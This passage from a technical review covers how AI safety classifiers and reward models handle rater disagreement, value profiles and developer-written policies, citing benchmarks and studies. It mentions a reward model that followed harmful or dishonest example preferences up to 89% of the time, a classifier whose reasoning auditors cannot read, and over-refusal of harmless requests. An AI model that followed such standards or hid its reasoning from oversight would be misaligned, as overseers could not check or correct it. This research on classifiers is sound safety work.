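Writing a separate profile for every rater raises the same privacy problems as rater IDs, so Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a few shared profiles would be enough. They took 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict every item's labels under each one. An algorithm then looked for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater was matched with the best-fitting profile in the set. They assigned each new rater to the profile that best predicted that rater's past labels. Unlike older ways of grouping raters, this method doesn't need raters to have labelled the same items.

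The next table gives the usable information in nats. The last column shows the most informative single demographic attribute.

| Dataset | 2 profiles | 4 profiles | 8 profiles | Each rater's own profile | Best demographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.091 (ideology) |
| Hate speech | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.010 (importance of religion) |
| DICES | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.002 (country) |
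| ValuePrism | −0.001 | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.286 | – |

On DICES, four shared profiles worked better than a separate profile for each rater, probably because the algorithm tests the profiles on a rater's actual labels and keeps the one that fits, while the encoder writes a profile without checking whether it predicts the rater's labels. ValuePrism is harder to condense because it contains thousands of different values.

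On OpinionQA, the algorithm divided people largely by political ideology, although it was not given that information. One of the two groups was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal. On DICES, the four groups cut across all the demographic categories. The two-profile version separated raters with a high tolerance for offensive language from those who reacted strongly to it, and some of the further profiles emphasized context and intent.

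The comparison with demographics is uneven, because matching a rater to a profile requires some of that rater's labels, and most chatbot users have never labelled anything. A developer could show users the eight descriptions and let them choose, so the profile would be declared rather than inferred. The experiment didn't test whether people would choose the profile that best predicts their labels.

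### Predicting individual ratings of harm

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) tested value profiles on prompts that safety models have to judge. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each of 5,692 prompts in 11 versions, from harmless to clearly harmful, and an algorithm selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One is a request for help making a consulting offer irresistible to top professors even though its benefits are minimal. For each selected prompt, 100 US raters rated from 0 to 100 how much harm a helpful answer could cause.

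The researchers used each rater's ratings of 100 prompts to predict that rater's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1 received either the 100 rated prompts or a value profile it had written from them. As a control, the researchers repeated both tests with the raters' average ratings in place of the individual's own. Both columns of the table show the mean error in predicting the individual's ratings, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

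| What GPT-4.1 received | Based on the rater's own ratings | Based on average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rated prompts | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| Value profile | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| Nothing about raters | 0.263 | 0.263 |

As in the earlier experiment, past ratings helped more than the profile. A profile could help just by explaining how people use the scale, so the control used a profile based on average ratings. This barely helped, which means most of the original profile's benefit came from information about the particular rater.

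But the profile achieved only 45% of the improvement that the rated prompts did, compared with over 70% in Sorensen and colleagues' large datasets. One difference is that nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to read profiles. The rating scale may matter too, since whether someone tends to put borderline requests at 30 or at 60 is easy to see from examples but hard to express as a value.

An error of 0.196 is still almost 20 points on the original scale, and a newer model, GPT-5, had nearly the same error (0.195) with the same examples. WildGuard, a safety classifier that was given no information about the raters, had an error of 0.364 when Li and colleagues used its probability of "harmful" as the rating, compared with 0.386 for random answers. WildGuard was trained to make yes-or-no decisions, so the scale puts it at a disadvantage, but its probabilities can't replace people's ratings of borderline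 prompts.

### What an inferred profile contains

An inferred profile is a guess about why someone chose certain labels, and it can predict new labels even if the guess is wrong. Some of the DICES profiles list a "lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", inconsistent standards, or a tendency to judge a conversation by its last message. These habits may well help the decoder, but nobody would declare them as values. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) deliberately includes habits, with a profile-writing prompt that covers strictness, wording and quirks as well as the criteria behind a rater's value judgments.

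Several values can also explain the same labels. A rater who marks an insult against a politician as unsafe may value civility or simply support that politician. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may choose between such explanations arbitrarily. Their prompt encourages this, since it allows speculation as long as the list is exhaustive.

Missing evidence causes a related error. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads people's conversations and scores ten basic values from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5. In pilot tests, the model gave low scores to values that had not come up, so the researchers added a "no data" option. With the same mistake, a safety profile could describe a rater who never saw an item about religion as someone who doesn't care about it.

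People don't agree about which values a text expresses either. In *Whose Values?* (2025), raters judged which of 19 values social media posts expressed, and their judgements had an average rank correlation of only 0.201. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. So asking human readers to write the profiles would not remove the guesswork.

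These errors matter little if the only aim is to predict labels, because past labels do that better, but they are a problem if a developer wants to tell people which values a model attributes to them, or to apply those values to situations unlike the labelled ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their profile, or write it themselves with help from an interview. They argue that it is fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by demographics they didn't choose. Writing their own profile would also let people decide what to reveal.

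### Values combined with background

Some models combine values with demographics. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiment, adding demographics to inferred profiles raised the usable information on OpinionQA from 0.117 to 0.158 nats, but it made no real difference on hate speech or DICES.

*Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors* (Parappan and Henao, 2025) combines values with demographics without inferring anything about individual raters. For each text, a language model (DeepSeek-R1) describes two values that people who call it safe might hold and two that people who call it unsafe might hold. A small neural network takes the average of the four descriptions' embeddings, along with embeddings of a rater's demographics, and predicts the probability that the rater says "unsafe". Because the value descriptions depend on the text and not the rater, any two raters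 with the same demographics get the same prediction for that text.

The researchers compared this model with Fleisig and colleagues' model, which takes the text and the rater's demographics as input. They tested both models on two versions of DICES and on D3, a set of social media comments.

| Measure | Model | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true share of "unsafe" | Values and demographics | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
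| | Text and demographics | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | Values and demographics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Text and demographics | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The calibration slopes measure something unusual, so they may be less decisive than they look. Parappan and Henao check how often an item's true share of "unsafe" labels falls within, for example, the middle 90% of the probabilities predicted for that item across raters. The slope is 1 if this happens for 90% of items and the percentages also match for narrower ranges.

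A perfect model can fail this test. On prompt 1, the correct predictions are 10% for 70 raters and 90% for the other 30. The middle 20% of these predictions are all 10%, so the true share of 34% lies outside them. The middle 90% range from 10% to 90% and include it. If every item were like prompt 1, the narrow range would never contain the true share and the wide range always would. A slope of 1 is therefore weak evidence that the predictions for individual raters are right.

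The correlations are easier to interpret, but they don't isolate the effect of the values. Unlike the older model, the new one also trains on a loss that rewards matching each item's label distribution. The researchers held out texts rather than raters, so rare combinations of demographics could again have identified individual raters.

### Raters who state their own values

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, the largest study to ask raters what they value. Each person rated the offensiveness of about 35 social media comments on a five-point scale and then completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns, such as care for others, loyalty and purity.

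Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for world regions. Personal values could explain much of the individual share, but that share also includes habits such as avoiding the top of the scale. The measured effect of values was modest. A rater who scored one point above the national average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average, and the figure for purity was 0.05. The strictest and most lenient regions differed by 0.39 points. Regional differences remained even among the half of raters given a short definition of extremely offensive language.

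In *D3CODE* (2024), the same research team sorted raters into six groups by their questionnaire answers. One group agreed strongly with statements about all six moral concerns, and most of its members came from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. Another group agreed least with the statements about most of the concerns, and its members came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China. The groups may partly reflect differences in how readily people agree with any questionnaire statement. The D3 comments that Parappan and Henao used come from this project, but their model used only three demographic features per rater and none of the moral answers.

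The effect of a value can also depend on the item, and averaging across items hides this. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 57 people complete a moral questionnaire and judge YouTube comments about six celebrities in public controversies. The answers divided the raters into a group of 41 and a group of 16 who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Neither gender nor age predicted a rater's group.

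On a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), both groups gave an average rating of 2.03. But their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. The smaller group was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient about comments on Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). That group had only 16 people, so a few unusual raters could produce these gaps. The significance test also treated each rating as if it came from a different person.

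Li and colleagues also asked their raters about values, using questionnaires on morality, life goals and empathy. They condensed the answers into three broad factors, which they call only weakly interpretable. Together with demographics, these factors explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or about 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits explained little partly because of the study's design. Most of the variation was between prompts, and a trait that makes someone stricter about some prompts and more lenient about others has little effect overall. Raters who leaned towards authority and power, for instance, gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children, though both effects were small.

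What people say about themselves elsewhere is even less reliable as a statement of values. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses commenters' other comments to predict their verdicts on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Statements about demographics helped more than statements of attitudes, a category that includes morals and values. The five past comments most similar to the new conflict worked best, with 71.4% accuracy, against 67.1% for five random comments. Since about 70% of all verdicts are "not in the wrong", even the best result is barely better than always giving that answer.

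Relying on volunteered comments would also represent some raters much better than others. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated the safety of AI-generated images and could add comments to explain their ratings. A third never commented, while 14% left more than 20 comments each.

Two results from Sorensen and colleagues' experiment compare stated values with inferred profiles and past labels. The first comes from ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a value, right or duty and the labels are the moral judgments that go with it. A decoder gained 0.358 nats from the name of the value, compared with 0.286 from an inferred profile and 0.305 from 32 past labels. A declared value can therefore be the best description available if the labels follow from it. In ValuePrism they do so by construction, because the labels don't come from a person who also has other concerns.

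The second result comes from real people, the PRISM raters, who had described themselves in their own words and written instructions for how a chatbot should behave. The self-descriptions contained 0.006 nats of usable information and the instructions 0.011, compared with 0.020 for inferred profiles. With margins of error of 0.004 to 0.008 on each loss, these differences are too small to show which is best. The harm ratings would allow a better test, because the same 100 people rated every prompt and completed the questionnaires, but Li and colleagues did not give GPT-4.1 the questionnaire answers.

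## Reward and safety models that take a stated value or policy

Developers can write a principle or policy first and then label items according to it, which produces labels that follow from a declared value, like those in ValuePrism. A model trained on these labels estimates P(y|x,v), and the developer can change v by editing a text instead of collecting new labels.

### One item, several right answers

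Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model uses it. If each training item appears with only one policy and one label, the model can learn to predict the label from the item alone. The remedy is to include items whose correct label changes with the policy, like the first one in this invented example.

| Item | Policy: no weapon sales | Policy: licensed weapon sales allowed |
|---|---|---|
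| A licensed dealer's advert for a hunting rifle | unsafe | safe |
| An offer to sell a rifle without a licence | unsafe | unsafe |
| A question about the history of rifles | safe | safe |

A model that ignores the policy can still label the second and third rows correctly. On the first row, if both policies are equally common, its expected accuracy is at most 50% and its average loss is at least one bit per label. Only items like the dealer's advert therefore train the model to use the policy. Each policy also needs both safe and unsafe items, or the model could learn to label every item "unsafe" when the policy sounds strict.

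*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when models are trained on one policy at a time. The study used 62 pairs of nearly identical images, in which an AI editor had removed the harmful detail from one image. People labelled every image under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that forbids even a kiss. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called every image safe under all five. It scored 100% on the policy it had trained on and zero on the other four.

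### A reward model that reads a principle

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, and scores each response by how well it follows the principle. Its 200 principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. One, for example, favours clear and concise language without jargon. These principles are closer to the disagreements over length and format in ordinary chat data than to moral values.

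To make the training data, language models wrote responses to each prompt while trying to follow a given principle. Four other language models scored each response from 1 to 5 and ranked the set. An algorithm kept the longest ranking in which most of the judges, for instance three of four, agreed with the order of each pair. This produced about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, on 150 of the principles. Because the models wrote new responses for each combination of prompt and principle, the same response doesn't systematically appear under different principles, as it does in the rifle example.

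The reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, reads all the responses together, writes out its reasoning and then gives scores and a ranking. Training samples several evaluations for each input and makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an evaluation is up to 0.15 for its format plus up to 0.85 for agreeing with the judges' consensus. Larger mistakes lower the reward more. For example, if the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers it more than swapping the last two.

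Yu and colleagues tested the model on the other 50 principles. The figures show how often each model ordered a pair of responses correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Best of three ordinary reward models | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model before training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
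| Trained to imitate correct evaluations | 62.3% |

A model that never saw a principle still got 67.4% of pairs right, presumably because some responses are better under almost any principle. A model can therefore achieve more than half of RewardAnything's advantage over guessing without following the principle. GPT-4.1's score may also be too high, since it was one of the four judges that set the correct answers. Two people checked whether each ranking in the test was valid, and they agreed with each other on 89% of the rankings.

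A second test gives better evidence that a written principle can counter a built-in bias. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a short, correct answer with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. Yu and colleagues told every model to put accuracy above style and length. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 84.4% of the time, Qwen3-8B 74.4%, and Skywork-Reward, a popular ordinary reward model, 52.6%.

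RewardAnything also served as the only source of reward for training a chatbot. It scored responses against a single principle that called for refusing harmful requests, rarely refusing harmless ones, and using a gentle tone and offering alternatives when refusing. After training on 2,000 prompts with no human preference data, the chatbot refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before and more often offered alternatives when it refused harmful ones.

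### A safety classifier that reads a policy

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a safety classifier whose training data pair the same item with different policies. The classifier takes a list of rules and some content, which can be a user's request, images, an assistant's reply or a combination. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", the rule that the content breaks and, if the developer wants it, the reasoning.

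The team started from items labelled under a default policy with more than 80 types of risk. They then edited the policy by widening or narrowing rules, adding exemptions or changing what counts as evidence of intent, and relabelled the same items. An unsafe item could become safe under a new exemption, or a safe item unsafe under a broader rule. A language model also proposed entirely new rules, for example about conduct in sports. The training prompts varied the wording, order and number of rules, and sometimes showed only their titles, so that the classifier couldn't rely on a familiar layout.

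In the first of two training stages, the classifier imitated examples, over a million of which included reasoning that goes through the policy one rule at a time. Each rule gets the label "hit", "not hit" or "not applicable". The first hit makes the content unsafe, and content is safe only if no rule applies.

Every output began with a quick verdict, and the reasoning after it tended to justify that verdict. The second stage used reinforcement learning to correct this. A correct final "safe" or "unsafe" earned a reward of 0.8, and the correct rule earned another 0.2. The update excluded the first word of the output, so training could reward reasoning that overturned a wrong first verdict.

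The team's benchmark includes 2,000 items with changed rules. The label changes from safe to unsafe in a quarter of them, changes from unsafe to safe in another quarter, and stays the same in the other half. A classifier that applied the default policy perfectly and ignored the changes would get 50% right. Across the team's tests with changed rules, SingGuard reached an average accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

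Several other systems use the same idea. DynaGuard is a classifier that checks conversations against rules supplied by the user. CoSA (Controllable Safety Alignment) trains the language model that writes the reply to follow a safety policy in its prompt, instead of adding a separate classifier. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) speeds up a classifier by replacing its written reasoning about the user's intent and the relevant rules with ten internal steps that produce no text. The classifier then writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". It was about 11 times faster than a similar-sized model that reasons in words. An auditor can check which rule it cites but can't read the reasoning behind the verdict.

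OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons in words from a policy that the developer supplies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the model is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to label content under a policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5.

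On older public data the results are mixed. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger version an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5, and 79.3% on ToxicChat, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5. The report also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. The users suggested in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* include developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk. A written policy is therefore most useful where labels are scarce or the rules change often.

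### Picking out the relevant values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can identify which of a user's values are relevant to a given question when most are not. Each invented user combines one of 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey with one of 16 sets of style preferences. The descriptions of these users come from what people said about themselves, unlike value profiles that a language model infers from labels. Each description contains about 200 statements about values and four about style.

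For each of 24 questions, such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two responses with opposing stances and then rewrote them in styles that vary in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. A model has to choose the response the user would prefer. The 288 users, 24 conversations, four style dimensions and six types of comparison give 165,888 preference pairs. The number is large because Ghate and colleagues reused the 24 conversations many times, so the results give little information about how accuracy varies between topics.

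They tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges. The table gives the best results.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| All value and style statements | about 75% |
| Only the relevant statements | over 99% |

Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given the relevant statements. Any similar model would therefore be likely to score nearly perfectly, so the last figure doesn't show that reward models can apply a relevant value in general. The right choice was clear from the responses, though, so the errors with full profiles come mainly from the extra statements.

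Reasoning before choosing a response helped some models. It raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by five or six percentage points when the prompt included the user's values. In one case, the user had said that God was not important in their life. Without reasoning, the model chose a response that affirmed faith, and with reasoning it chose one that acknowledged secular alternatives.

When given no information about the user, all six models preferred secular responses, which gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. Once the prompt described the user, accuracy was only one or two points higher for secular users than for traditional ones, so this preference matters most when no value is declared.

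Style had a larger effect. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which was more important, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 at most. They still favoured style when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the imbalance in length was not the cause.

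The responses themselves may explain part of this result. On topics such as abortion, the response that fits the user's values less well may only be more neutral, which makes the difference in values harder to notice than the difference in style. Choosing based on style is also not clearly a mistake if the user hasn't set a priority. Accuracy rose when the prompt set the right priority, so a developer who wants values to come first should state that in the prompt.

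### Long and unfamiliar policies

The models in EVALUESTEER date from 2025 or earlier. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on written safety policies. The benchmark has 3,000 policies, 61,699 distinct rules and 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud. A model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually about six.

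The policies come in three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each rule applies independently of the others. In one privacy example, a rule requires the chatbot to make clear that its guidance on using a person's social media posts is not legal advice. At the second level, rules can change the effect of other rules. An exception waives that requirement if the user is under pressure from an editor and a deadline, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer approves. The third level rewrites the rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

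The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right. In the last three rows, the model judged one rule at a time, with any related rules already picked out for it.

| Model | How it received the rules | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
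| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores understate how well the models judge single rules, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report the number of wrong rules as a share of all the rules that either the model or the answer key lists. For GPT-5.5 with whole policies, this was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%. If missed violations and false alarms are about equally common, that is roughly 0.6, 1 and 2.5 mistakes per conversation, in policies that average 16, 29 and 33 rules. A platform could tolerate many of these mistakes if it only needs to decide whether to block a conversation, but not if it must tell users which rule they broke.

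OpenAI's dedicated safety model had little trouble with interacting rules when someone else had sorted them, but it almost never handled a whole policy containing such rules correctly, mostly because it combined them poorly. A developer can reduce the problem by checking rules separately, though this costs more. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, mainly with invented terms. On a sample of the benchmark, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside a coding agent that can break the task into steps raised its exact matches on interacting rules from 33.3% to 41.1%.

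Irrelevant rules caused fewer errors here than irrelevant statements did in EVALUESTEER. About half of the first-level rules are distractors on the same topic as the conversation, yet rules that did apply often caused over 90% of the errors. A typical mistake was to match a keyword without checking who had said it. For example, GPT-5.5 could treat a claim the chatbot quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. When rules interacted, models often applied an exception because of one suggestive phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. With invented terms, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as broken when that rule only determined whether another rule was broken.

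The answer key also has errors. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with the models over 90% of the time. Even rare errors in the key matter under exact matching. If each label were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, only 72% of lists for 33 rules would be completely correct. The benchmark has no human score, so it doesn't show whether a trained moderator would do better.

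### When built-in judgments override the text

A classifier can give the right verdict without following the policy if the policy forbids something the classifier would have flagged anyway. Li and colleagues tested for this by deleting the rule that an unsafe item broke, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. In a second test, they reordered the rules, which should not change the verdict.

| Model | Says "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
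|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model with the original policies but the worst at responding to the deletion. Li and colleagues conclude that its training on policies had weakened its ability to reason about them. The comparison may overstate how well Qwen3-4B without reasoning responded to the deletion, because its F1 score was only 27% with the complete policy and it may have output "safe" too often. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning had about the same F1 score as DynaGuard and responded to the deletion far more often.

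When Li and colleagues deleted the entire policy, all three models classified almost every item as safe. DynaGuard therefore responds to the presence of rules, but it often fails to check whether the item breaks one.

Models tested on the images from Piao and colleagues failed in the same way when the policy contradicted common ideas of harm. Under the policy that permits everything, Qwen2.5-VL-7B allowed only 47% of images, and QwenGuard-7B, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, allowed 16%. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images were unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time would give an F1 score of 74. Only the model fine-tuned on that policy scored higher.

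The policy's wording also affects how much the model has to fill in, and better training can't fix a policy that doesn't settle the case. Yu and colleagues compared versions of a principle on RM-Bench and found that ordered priorities and structured rules generally worked better than loose descriptions. Human raters given the short definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment also had to fill in gaps with their own judgment.

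### Verdicts and probabilities

Most of these systems return a verdict. LPG outputs "safe" or lists the broken rules. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that makes OpenAI's model end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". RewardAnything scores responses from 1 to 5. These scores rank the responses but don't estimate how likely a person applying the principle would be to prefer one.

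SingGuard computes a confidence by taking the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" at the start of the output and dividing the larger by their sum. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence is 67%. In one mode, the classifier stops there if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise reasons through the rules. This mode works as long as harder items tend to get lower confidence, even if verdicts with 67% confidence are right 90% of the time.

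Reasoning makes probabilities harder to obtain. After a model has written an argument that a rule applies, it will usually give "unsafe" a probability near 100%, but a second attempt might have produced the opposite argument. The model's overall probability is an average over all the arguments z that it might write:

P(y|x,v) = Σ_z P(z|x,v) P(y|x,v,z)

A developer can estimate this by running the model many times and counting the verdicts, which multiplies the computation needed. Ni and colleagues found that counting sampled answers usually predicted disagreement less well than asking the model for a percentage, so the developer would still need to test the estimate against people's labels.

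*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a calibrated reward model, although its model infers the standard from example preferences instead of reading a stated one. For two responses, the model predicts a probability μ that the first is better and a number τ that is larger when μ is more certain. Together they define a Beta distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

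A penalty in training keeps the model from becoming completely certain. For a single training label with N examples in the prompt, the best values are

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the highest probability that training encourages is 98.8%. This limit depends on the number of examples and not on how much people disagree about the pair.

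To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed the preference in a fraction of the examples, from none to all, and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. Ideally the two percentages would match. The average gap was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for a language model acting as a judge. But the researchers chose the target mixture, so it doesn't represent the share of people who would pick each response. The test also counts choices across many pairs, so a model that was completely certain about every pair could pass by following the reversed preference on 30% of them when 30% of the examples were reversed. On another test, the model followed reversed examples up to 89% of the time even when they favoured harmful or dishonest responses, so somebody has to limit which standards it accepts.

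The training and test data are a deeper obstacle to calibration, because they leave out most of the cases in which a policy has no single clear answer. RewardAnything learns from rankings on which most judges agree. SingGuard keeps items without reliable labels only if several language models agreed on them. Zhang and colleagues removed cases that their reviewers found ambiguous, and EVALUESTEER contains only conversations that GPT-4.1 could solve. A model trained on such data learns to treat every policy as settling every item, and the resulting overconfidence can't be detected with a benchmark that has no ambiguous items.

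People applying a short, vague policy disagree more than people applying detailed guidelines, so a calibrated model should give less extreme probabilities when the policy is vague. A developer could test this by having raters apply a short and a detailed version of the same policy, then comparing the model's probabilities with the raters' votes. The developer could also train the model on the individual votes, as Sorensen and colleagues did with their decoder.

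## What happens to minority views

A minority view can be lost when a majority vote discards it, when an average dilutes it, or when a group label or value text misdescribes the person who holds it. All three can happen on prompt 1 from the opening example, which 7 of the 70 raters who hold value A and 27 of the 30 who hold value B call unsafe. A majority vote labels the prompt "safe" and discards 34 objections. A soft label records them as 34% "unsafe", which describes neither group. A model conditioned on value B will predict "unsafe" for all 30 holders of B, although three of them disagree.

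### Deletion by majority vote

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the divided test posts, the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output layer for each of 106 raters. The last version labels a new post by averaging the predictions of all 106 layers.

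| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Layer for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on divided posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hateful–offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Predictions on divided posts that match a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful–offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

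Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so some drop on divided posts is unavoidable. If two raters say "hateful" and one says "offensive", a rater chosen at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. A model that predicts the minority label is also counted as wrong.

The confidence of the model trained on majority labels is more worrying. The model was right on 59.5% of the items where raters split between hateful and offensive, but its confidence averaged 71% even on those it got wrong. A moderator who sees "hateful, 71%" has little reason to suspect that most raters chose a different label.

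Using separate layers didn't preserve the minority labels, probably because averaging 106 predictions dilutes what a few layers have learned. On divided posts with "offensive" as the majority label, accuracy was 24.5% with separate layers, compared with 45.4% with majority labels. The averaging may also explain the lower confidence, because conflicting predictions average to a less extreme value.

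HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps to rule out careless reading. When one rater said "hateful" and another "offensive", their highlights overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed. They seem to have reacted to the same words but applied different thresholds for "hateful". The study had three raters per post and no information about them, so it can't show whether their values differed or the definition of "hateful" was unclear.

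A project can raise its agreement score by removing raters who diverge, as the literature review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out, but this can remove minority views before any votes are counted. Making raters pick one winner can also discard views that most of them hold. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters could select several responses to a prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least one response had majority support but lost to another that also did. The dataset is small, with 321 sets of selections.

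However, some dissent isn't a stable view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) re-analyses the harm ratings from PLURIHARMS and finds that the least consistent raters were more permissive than the most consistent ones. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Part of a permissive minority may therefore be noise. But removing inconsistent raters makes the labels stricter, so it isn't a neutral correction.

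Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale, and recruiting raters from the communities that the posts target. Those raters would see abuse aimed at their own community, so the researchers also call for fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules they inferred for minority groups to those they inferred for the majority, which requires no new labels. The combined model would flag a conversation if any group's rules flagged it, so it would not help a minority that finds the majority too strict.

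### Dilution and group calibration

A model that predicts 34% for everyone on prompt 1 matches the population rate exactly. But its prediction is 24 percentage points too high for holders of A, whose true rate is 10%, and 56 points too low for holders of B, whose true rate is 90%. The errors cancel in the population average because 0.7 × 24 = 0.3 × 56.

With two groups, the population average misses each group by the gap between them times the other group's share, so the smaller group always has the larger error. Here the error is 80 × 0.3 = 24 points for the larger group and 80 × 0.7 = 56 points for the smaller one. Predicting 50% would make both errors 40 points, but it would be wrong for the population.

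Group calibration rules out this kind of error. A model is group calibrated if, for every group g and every predicted probability q,

P(y = "unsafe" | prediction = q, group = g) = q

In words, when the model predicts 34% for members of a group, 34% of their labels should be "unsafe".

Group calibration doesn't guarantee good predictions for each item. Across prompts 1 and 2, holders of B say "unsafe" 90% and 34% of the time, an average of 62%, and holders of A say it 10% and 34% of the time, an average of 22%. A model that always predicts 62% for B and 22% for A is group calibrated over the two prompts, but on each prompt it is wrong by 28 points for B and 12 for A. A developer therefore also needs to check whether the model correctly predicts which items a group objects to.

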